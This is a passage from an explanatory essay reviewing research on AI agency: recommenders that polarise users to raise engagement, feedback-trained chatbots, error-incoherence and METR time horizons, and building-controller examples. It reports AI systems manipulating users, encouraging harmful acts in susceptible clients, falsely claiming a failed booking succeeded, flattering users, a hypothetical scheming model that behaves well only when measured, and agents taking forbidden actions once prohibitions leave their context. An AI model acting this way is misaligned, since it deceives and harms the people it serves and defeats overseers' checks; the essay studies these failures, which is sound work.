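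Moving the learners between copies of the environment succeeded in the small tests but did not work well in the news feed. It would have a further problem on a real social network, because the method assumes that the copies don't influence one another, but users in different groups share posts and talk to each other.

### Penalising changes of taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares myopic and long-horizon recommenders in a simulation where each user's taste and each article is a direction on a circle. The closer the two directions, the more engagement the article produces. Users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. They also choose less randomly when their tastes are near certain points on the circle, so a recommender gets more engagement from users with those tastes.

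To judge whether a change of taste was unwanted, the researchers listed a few "safe shifts" that they trusted not to be especially harmful, and treated large departures from these as suspect. This let them avoid defining good and bad changes. One safe shift was for tastes to stay as they were at the start. Another was for tastes to develop as they would under a recommender that chose at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

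They then valued the articles each user had chosen by the user's current taste, by the initial taste, and by the taste the user would have had under the random feed. Suppose someone joins for gardening articles and ends up clicking on celebrity gossip. The gossip may have a high value by their current taste, but it has little value by their initial taste. The penalised recommenders learned from all three values, weighted equally, and the others learned only from the value by current taste.

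| Recommender | By current taste | By initial taste | By taste under random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and moved users furthest from where they began, mostly to a single region of the circle. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender had the highest sum of any system. Planning ahead made the outcome worse when the objective left out changes in users' tastes and better when it included them. This suggests that a long horizon mainly amplifies whatever the objective rewards.

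The researchers trained the penalised systems on exactly these three values, so the systems' high sums are not independent evidence that users were better off. The penalty also lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company that relies on advertising might not accept. The penalty would also count against a recommender that introduced someone to a subject they came to love.

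A real platform can't observe users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from simulated users' past choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated how harmful the worse ones were. For an unpenalised long-horizon system trained against this model, the estimated sum was 7.17 and the true sum was 3.36. For the penalised system, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true sum of 15.52.

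### Polarise first, satisfy later

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use the term "user tampering" for when a recommender manipulates people's opinions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement. They call tampering learnable if the recommender can affect a user's opinions and would earn more reward by doing so. They argue that it is learnable in practically all the leading designs based on reinforcement learning, because these systems have to learn from how users respond over time.

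By their definition, a system exploits the opportunity if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions. This test is useful because it doesn't require deciding what the system is trying to do. Researchers can run it in a simulator by switching off the effect, retraining the system and comparing the two policies, but they can't do this on a live platform.

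Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political articles in turn, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Based on studies of real social media users, they assume that articles from the opposing side make users more partisan. This makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

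Showing this user only left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the chance to 75%, those eight would earn only 0.8 clicks, but the remaining 22 articles would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

A Q-learning recommender learned a strategy of this kind. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings. It then showed mainly right-wing articles for about a quarter of the session, and mainly left-wing ones after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It served the existing tastes of centrists, whose opinions it could not usefully change. The strategy also generalised to users whose profiles had not occurred in training.

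A simple policy that chose at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards to the polarising policy. Yet repeated training kept producing the polarising one. An engineer could therefore have avoided most of the manipulation with little loss of reward, but only after noticing it, and the reward alone would not have revealed it.

All three studies are simulations in which the researchers built in a way for recommendations to change people. They show that training can produce recommenders that exploit this influence, but they don't estimate how much recommendations can change people on a real platform. Making the recommenders myopic didn't keep tastes from shifting. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system can lack an incentive to change preferences without having an incentive to preserve them.

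### What happens on real platforms

Real people may be harder to change than simulated ones. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feed to one that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. But over three months the change had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded people did not change attitudes either.

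*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. Active US users of X, formerly Twitter, were randomly assigned to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used the platform more and moved towards more conservative positions. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) puts the number of participants at nearly 5,000 and lists the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine among the topics most affected.

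The two sets of results may be compatible. If an algorithm changes people when they first use it and the change lasts, then turning it off years later will appear to do nothing. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that the effects on X persisted after people returned to the chronological feed, possibly because people follow accounts they discover through the algorithm, and those accounts then appear in their chronological feed too. The Facebook and Instagram results would then be evidence about whether turning the algorithm off reverses its effects, but only weak evidence about whether it caused them in the first place. But the platforms, years and algorithms also differed, so this explanation remains a guess.

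If it is right, it limits a company's control over a recommender's effects. The company can switch the system off in an afternoon, but that would not restore the opinions its users had before.

There is also good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what people want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the top ten tweets from the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users and asked them about each tweet. Tweets from the algorithmic feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and left users feeling worse about that side. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (0.06), but its political tweets lower (−0.18).

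A myopic system with a misspecified objective is enough to explain this result, so the result does not show that the recommender planned ahead. As Milli and colleagues describe it, Twitter's algorithm mainly predicted how a user would react to each tweet, for instance by replying or lingering on it. The study also covered only one moment in time, so it can't show whether users' tastes later changed.

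Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see, which made the feed less angry and less partisan. But hostility towards the reader's political opponents stayed about the same, and the improvement came mainly from removing posts by those opponents. There were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so there may have been few polite ones from the other side to include. Still, the result suggests that ranking by stated wishes instead of clicks would change how the proxy differs from the goal, but would not eliminate the difference.

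None of these studies tests the central claim from the simulations, that a recommender trained over a longer horizon changes people more than a myopic one with the same objective. They compare an algorithm with a chronological list, so they can't separate the effect of the horizon from the algorithm's other effects. The shift on X may not have made users any easier to predict. A direct test would randomly assign users to recommenders with different discount factors and follow their interests for months, which would probably require a platform's cooperation. Even that test would miss an effect Milli and colleagues mention, that ranking changes what people post and therefore what everyone sees.

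### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot that learns from users' ratings can also raise its score by influencing the people who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Before this training, the main model's behaviour was almost always acceptable, though it sometimes gave bad advice. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage simulated therapy clients who wanted to hear that taking drugs or stealing was fine. It also learned to tell the user that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, since the user could not see the error.

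In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy clients would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from clues in their descriptions and gave the others appropriate advice. If it gave harmful answers to 80% of the susceptible clients and to nobody else, only 1.6% of all conversations would be harmful, and a standard test without the relevant clues might find none. The model scored no differently on public tests for flattery and toxicity than it had before training.

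To learn this behaviour, the model needed only an objective that rewarded pleasing people and enough information to tell them apart. Planning can't explain it, because each therapy conversation consisted of a single exchange. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute the lack of increase to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

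Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the scores on the public tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and it stopped the lies about bookings. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

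The study's users were all simulated by language models. Similar behaviour appeared with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the update combined several changes, the effect of the ratings alone is unknown. OpenAI also did not report that the updated model singled out susceptible people, as the model in the study did.

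OpenAI's tests gave little warning of the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it only three days later.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. There is a good case for this, because someone may enjoy flattery today and regret next month that nobody questioned their business plan. Later ratings would therefore contain information that immediate ones lack. Milli and colleagues mention a similar proposal for recommenders, which uses people's return to a platform as a sign that they found it valuable.

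But people may also return because they have become dependent, and a system rewarded for their satisfaction months later could earn more reward by making them dependent. It would be safer to keep long-term ratings out of training and use them only to choose between finished versions. Choosing this way is still a weak form of the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because a version that had made its users easier to please would tend to be chosen. The learners in those experiments failed more often when the population was larger and selection was more frequent, so a company that compares three versions a year faces much less risk than one that automatically compares hundreds every week.

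## Wrong goals or inconsistency: how capable systems fail

A capable system that does something unintended may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may behave differently each time. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin in level after level, and the chatbot trained on simulated ratings kept targeting the same kind of client with bad advice. An observer can learn to expect failures like these. But a language-model agent may also fail a task on one attempt and complete the identical task on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random and a small early difference can change the rest of the attempt.

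The remedy depends on whether a system has the wrong goal or behaves inconsistently. If it steadily pursues the wrong goal, running it again won't help, and every copy will fail in the same situation, so its developers have to change the objective or the training. If it is inconsistent, nobody can tell which attempts will fail, but comparing several attempts will expose many of the failures.

### Two models with the same error rate

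Suppose two models each get 20% of answers wrong on a list of 100 questions. Model A always misses the same 20 questions, while Model B has a 20% chance of missing any question each time it tries. A single test shows which questions A misses, and its user can then send those to a person, but asking A repeatedly leaves its error rate at 20%. Testing can't show in advance which questions B will miss, but if B answers every question three times and the user takes the majority answer, its error rate falls to about 10%, and with eleven attempts to about 1%.

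Statisticians describe the difference with two terms. Bias is the gap between a system's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. If errors are squared, then

error = bias² + variance.

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, A's average answer on each question it misses is 0, so its squared bias there is 1 and its variance is 0. B averages 0.8 on every question, so its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. These add up to an error rate of 0.20, the same as A's.

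Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

Error-incoherence is 0 for A and 0.16/0.20 = 0.8 for B. A model that failed at random only 1% of the time would have an error-incoherence of 0.99, so a model can have a high value and still make very few errors.

### What happens when models reason for longer

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured error-incoherence in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. They kept each model fixed and ran it on the same question repeatedly, generally at least 30 times, whereas studies of bias and variance usually retrain a model several times, much as D'Amour and colleagues did.

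Their tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and a set of questions about AI safety. In SWE-bench, agents had to fix bugs in real software, and the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the split that compares probabilities instead of squared errors, but other versions gave similar results.

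In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the average length of a model's reasoning on a question, or with the number of actions the model took. One of the safety questions was about the model being disconnected, and Sonnet 4 responded to it differently in nearly every attempt.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain the link between longer reasoning and higher error-incoherence. To check, the researchers compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate. The same was true of SWE-bench attempts with more actions.

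When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, a setting that makes them think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so we can't conclude that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Perhaps attempts that go wrong tend both to take longer and to produce unusual results. Unusual length would then be a warning sign, and a developer could have a person check any agent that has taken far more steps than it normally needs.

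### Larger models and repeated attempts

Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate on all groups of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

The clearest rise came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so a growing share of the remaining error came from inconsistency. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

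Averaging several attempts reduced variance but not bias, as theory predicts. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. For model B, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and the squared error from 0.20 to 0.08. Bias would then make up half of the error.

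This remedy works only if people can discard the bad attempts. A coding agent can write ten versions of a repair, run the tests on each and keep the best one, but it can't undo an email it has sent to a customer.

### Accidents or hidden goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe none of their tasks had a meaningfully misspecified objective, and they worry that where an objective is wrong, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve, because training removes the other errors and leaves that one. The boat in the lagoon had a wrong objective, so with perfect training it would circle every time and its error-incoherence would be 0.

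The paper and its accompanying blog post drew strong criticism. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure reveals little about danger, because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it would hardly ever go wrong. It also finds the evidence on model size weaker than the abstract suggests. In the Gemma3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. One commenter added that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, so the measure would count its losses as incoherence.

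Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, apologised for parts of the blog post, which he called sloppy, and revised it. He defended the paper, saying that greater ability does not consistently reduce error-incoherence and that the link between error-incoherence and task length is extremely robust. He would also rather face a model with high variance and low bias, because any unwanted goal it pursued would be less likely to stay the same across copies or over time. Another researcher on the paper conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

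They also disagreed about deception. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome its designers did not want. That seems right for a model that schemes during the measurement, but the critic meant a model that behaves well whenever someone is measuring it, so its scheming would add nothing to either term.

A rare but systematic failure can also matter more than all the random ones together. Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs and fails at random in 5% of them, at a cost of $100 each time. In five other jobs it has access to the company's backups, and it deletes them every time, at a cost of $200,000. The random failures cost about $50,000 and the deletions $1 million. Yet the agent's error-incoherence would be about 94%, because the measure doesn't weight failures by their cost. A benchmark might well miss the deletions,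 because it might not include any jobs where the agent has access to backups.

The results are still some evidence about goals. Another commenter pointed out that a system with good abilities and a wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent, should fail consistently. If more capable models mostly fail inconsistently, that counts a little against the fear that abilities will carry over to new situations better than goals do, though the commenter called it "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure of inconsistency combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

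### How success declines with the length of a task

If attempts scatter more as they get longer, long jobs should be especially unreliable. The best-known evidence on long jobs is METR's time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, and defines a task's length as an average of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against task length. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 50% horizons, the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50%. An 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. Both measure the difficulty of tasks, not the time an agent spends working, which is typically several times shorter than a person's.

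Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple account of these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in the time a person would need. Its chance of success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ is its half-life:

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T₅₀).

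An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Setting the chance to 0.8 and solving for t gives

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 × T₅₀.

For a 99% chance of success, the task can be only about 1/70 as long as the half-life. Ord suggested that long tasks might consist of many steps that the agent has to get right, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

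Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From this, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, reports that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

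Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much worse. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's estimate of 289 minutes for its 50% horizon. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 on the same tasks. Opus should have failed about 6% of 27-minute tasks, whereas METR's curve shows it failing 20%. The 50% horizon is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even the bottom of that range, though, predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is longer than METR measured.

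The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons persisted in the next model. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about 63 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.07, whereas a constant failure rate would give 0.32. These figures are approximate because in March METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR's estimates are unreliable above 16 hours, so the strongest models no longer have a reliable 50% horizon to compare with their 80% horizon.

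### Does the failure rate fall, or do the tasks differ?

One explanation of the gap is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets, perhaps because the early decisions are the dangerous ones. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a standard formula that has one more parameter, k. The chance of failing per minute is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The 80% horizon becomes

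T₈₀ = T₅₀ × 0.322^(1/k).

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate. For Opus 4.5, a k of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. A k of about 0.48 would fit. Ord had expected Opus to have a more human-like k and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other models.

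But Ord pointed out in 2025 that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and that averaging over them would make the failure rate seem to fall even if it was constant within each task. For example, suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 50 hours. The last column of the table shows what a single constant rate would predict from the result on 30-minute tasks.

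| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks | Single constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 99% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 99% | 62% | 56% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 97% | 52% | 31% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 95% | 47% | 10% |

The overall success rate declines more and more slowly, although the agent never gets safer as it works. By four hours, almost all its successes are on easy tasks because it fails nearly all the hard ones.

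Opus 4.5's results look somewhat like this. According to a commenter on the post that quotes METR's estimate, the model completed about half of the tasks that take people four to sixteen hours, but only a quarter of those that take two to four hours, most of which concern cybersecurity. The kind of task evidently matters as well as its length.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't show how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could have produced the fitted curve exactly, and so could a mixture of tasks with rising failure rates. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is 0.09, so its curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

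Running the same task twice can show whether the failure rate changes during a task. In the table, the chance that two attempts at a 30-minute task both succeed is 25% for hard tasks and 99% for easy ones, or 62% overall. That equals the chance of success on a one-hour task, as it must when the failure rate within each task is constant. If failure were most likely in the early minutes, two 30-minute attempts would both succeed less often than one one-hour attempt, because they would go through those minutes twice. If failure became more likely with time, they would both succeed more often.

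Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell during a task. For five leading models in the older set of tasks, the results pointed towards a rising rate. In the newer set, this sign of a rising rate disappeared for the leading models when Zhao used only the tasks that people had timed. The method also assumes, among other things, that hard tasks are equally common at every length, which the data can't confirm. Zhao recommends testing agents on the same task at several lengths to separate the two explanations.

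### What repeated runs reveal

METR's records are also evidence on whether agents fail consistently. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, with chances of success that depended only on the model and the task's length, the figure would have been about 60%.

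For example, METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its error-incoherence on tasks of this length would be only about 17%.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the picture of a hot mess, because the two measurements differ. METR scores attempts only as pass or fail, so an agent that failed in six different ways would count as perfectly consistent. Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter with longer attempts and did not claim that variance dominates in every case. Consistent failure on METR's tasks probably reflects a lack of ability much more often than a wrong goal. The critics of Hägele and colleagues' paper made a similar point about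 its artificial task, where small networks had high bias because they were bad at following the right path. Bias therefore can't be read as a measure of misaligned goals.

This pattern limits how much a user gains by retrying. If each attempt at any two-hour task had an independent 50% chance of success, a user who made three attempts and could reliably recognise a good result would have an 87.5% chance of getting one. With GPT-5's pattern, three attempts raise the chance only to about 62.5%, because the model fails a third of the tasks however often it tries.

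High reliability is even harder to forecast. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are roughly equally difficult for AI, which suggests that small changes in success rate could move an 80% horizon a long way within that range. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, falls within it. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although both fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A company that needs 99% reliability on one kind of job would have to test the agent on that job, and would need about 300 representative runs without a failure to be reasonably confident.

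## How the properties act together, and which others matter

A thermostat pursues a goal, a chess engine plans far ahead, a welding robot acts without anyone's approval, and training leaves much of a retina model's behaviour open. People control all of these without much difficulty. Chan and colleagues hold that the four properties increase agency particularly in combination, but they say little about why a combination should be worse than its parts. The argument seems to run like this:

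1. Underspecification leaves several behaviours open.
2. Goal-directedness selects among them by score, and a flaw in the objective may give a harmful behaviour the highest score.
3. Long-term planning enlarges the set of behaviours to select from and delays their effects.
4. Directness of impact removes the point at which a person would notice a bad choice.
5. So a system with all four properties is harder to predict and control than their separate effects would suggest.

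### Five controllers for one building

Suppose the owner of an office building wants a lower energy bill. The simplest controller follows a timetable that sets the heating to 21°C and runs the fans at a fixed speed from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. It has one possible course of action, and anyone who has read the timetable can predict what it will do.

An underspecified controller chooses among ten combinations of heating and ventilation each hour, having learned to imitate the caretaker's past choices. The records do not show whether he was responding to the weather or to the number of people in the building, so the controller may heat empty offices on a cold bank holiday. Nothing in this controller favours such bad options. The first premise is only that they remain available, which is consistent with the fact that almost every learned system is underspecified to some degree and most cause little trouble.

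A goal-directed controller estimates what each of the ten settings would cost over the next hour and recommends the cheapest one that keeps the offices at 19°C or more during working hours. The owner forgot to mention fresh air, which costs money to warm, so the cheapest setting always has the fans at their minimum. The caretaker, who has to approve each setting, sees this on the first morning and has a fresh-air rule added. With only ten options to compare, goal-directedness makes the controller easier to predict, because anyone who knows the objective could have guessed that the fans would stay at their minimum. Knowing the objective doesn't help much when nobody can work out which option is best.

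A planning controller chooses settings for the next twenty hours together. Ten options an hour give 10 courses of action over one hour but 10²⁰ over twenty, and a person checking a million a second would need over three million years to check them all. The controller now finds that it can heat the building on cheap night-time electricity with the fans off, and so use less of the expensive electricity in the morning. The controller that looked only one hour ahead would never have done this, because heating an empty building raises the cost of that hour. The caretaker approves each setting, since nobody needs fresh air at 3 a.m. But moisture left over from the day condenses on the cold outer walls, and after some weeks mould grows there.

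Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the same difficulty in language-model agents, whose failures can come from a series of individually reasonable decisions that add up to a bad result. Planning can also make a system behave better, however, as it did for the simulated recommender with a penalty for changing users' tastes. A controller that looked a year ahead and counted repairs as a cost would keep the walls dry. But this works only for damage that the designers thought to include and that falls within the planning horizon.

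The last controller operates the fans and valves itself.

| Version | Courses of action | What the caretaker can check beforehand | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | 1 | Everything | None expected |
| Adds underspecification | 10 an hour | Each setting | Overheated or cold offices, the same day |
| Adds goal-directedness | 10 an hour | Each setting | Fans at minimum on the screen, before any harm |
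| Adds planning | 10²⁰ over twenty hours | Each setting, but not the whole plan | Mould, after some weeks |
| Adds directness | 10²⁰ over twenty hours | Nothing | Mould, after some weeks |

The last two rows have the same outcome, which is a difficulty for the fourth premise. If the caretaker would have approved the night settings anyway, removing him doesn't change that outcome, and directness adds less to this combination than it would have added to the goal-directed version alone. But as in the benefits office, repeated review can reveal a faulty rule, and staff time limits the number of decisions. A caretaker who sees the fans off for the twentieth night running may ask why. Without him, the owner could install the fully automatic version in two hundred buildings before the first winter, and mould would then appear in many of them at about the same time.

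### Worse than the sum?

The properties could multiply each other's effects, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one course of action in a million scores better on the objective than every acceptable course, because it damages something the objective leaves out. The table gives the chance that a controller picks such a course.

| How the controller chooses | 10 courses available | 10²⁰ courses available |
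|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The cheapest course | 1 in 100,000 | Practically certain |

A controller that selects by cost from 10²⁰ courses is almost certain to choose a harmful one. The chance is very small if it selects by cost from only ten courses, or picks at random from all 10²⁰. A real controller couldn't compare 10²⁰ courses, but if it compared a million of them, the chance of a harmful choice would still be 63%.

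A caretaker who catches 90% of harmful choices would reduce the 63% to 6.3%, so removing him adds nearly 57 percentage points of risk. For a controller that picks at random, removing him adds less than one in a million, although the risk becomes ten times as large in both cases. Whether the combination is "worse than the sum" therefore depends partly on whether one adds risks or multiplies them. An owner deciding whether to dismiss the caretaker should care about the added percentage points. A stronger interaction would also appear when multiplying risks. Planning may well produce one, because a caretaker who catches 90% of harmful settings might catch only 20% of harmful plans.

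The figure of one in a million is invented, and the share of harmful courses could fall as plans get longer, so it helps to look at real systems that have only some of the properties. AlphaGo and welding arms are two examples, and both fit the argument. AlphaGo pursued a win and looked many moves ahead, and its designers didn't specify how it should win. Its moves baffled experts, but they affected only a board, and the system was easy to control. A welding arm affects the world directly but follows a prescribed path, and its owner can predict nearly everything it does.

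Two other cases show that a system can do harm without combining these properties. Robodebt had almost none of them except directness, and the health risk score that predicted costs was only used to advise people. But anyone who knew Robodebt's rule or the score's objective could have predicted its errors. The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about prediction and control than about how much harm a system does.

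Chan and colleagues cite DeepMind's and Google's use of reinforcement learning to control commercial cooling systems and data centres. Such a controller can have all four properties to some degree, yet Chan and colleagues mention no trouble with these systems. A plausible reason is that the controller can adjust only a limited set of equipment, and operators can quickly measure whether the machines are getting too hot. If so, the range of things a system can affect matters, as well as how it chooses its actions.

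### What a controlled test would vary

AlphaGo and a welding arm differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show much about the effect of each property. A proper test would keep the task the same and try all 16 combinations of the four properties being present or absent. In a simulated building, a controller could have two approved settings or ten, imitate the caretaker or minimise cost, look one hour ahead or twenty, and wait for approval or act. The versions without underspecification couldn't just follow the timetable, because goal-directedness and planning can't affect a controller that has only one course of action. Running each version through a hundred simulated winters would give 1,600 runs. The researchers would record how well independent engineers predicted the results, and how often a caretaker who wanted a change could make it before any damage occurred.

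If r is the rate of failure, the interaction between two properties A and B is

interaction = r(both) − r(A only) − r(B only) + r(neither).

It is zero if the effects simply add up, and positive if the combination is worse than the sum.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of all four properties. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers, including the one by Chan and colleagues, and classified none as a controlled experiment. Most were conceptual or legal. Because Raji and Bashir searched for work on governance, they could easily have missed technical experiments.

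*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of these properties in combination. The researchers gave five language models simulated jobs, such as sorting a mailbox without permission to delete messages. They varied whether the agent was under pressure, for example from a deadline, whether it could still see what it was forbidden to do, and whether a forbidden action was available. There was always an acceptable way to finish the job. In ordinary long tasks, when an agent's history grows too long, the surrounding program replaces it with a summary. The researchers used this step to remove the prohibitions, leaving them out of the summary in half the runs.

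The table shows how often the agents took a forbidden action in 1,200 runs. The researchers' reported effects imply the figure of 9%.

| | Prohibitions visible | Prohibitions missing |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden action available | 0% | 0% |
| Forbidden action available | About 9% | 55% |

The interaction is 55 − 9 − 0 + 0, or about 46 percentage points. Part of it was built into the design, because an agent can't take a forbidden action that doesn't exist, which makes the zeros true by definition. The comparison between 9% and 55% is more informative, and it fits what Huang and colleagues found about unstated limits. Pressure alone made a difference of only about 3 points.

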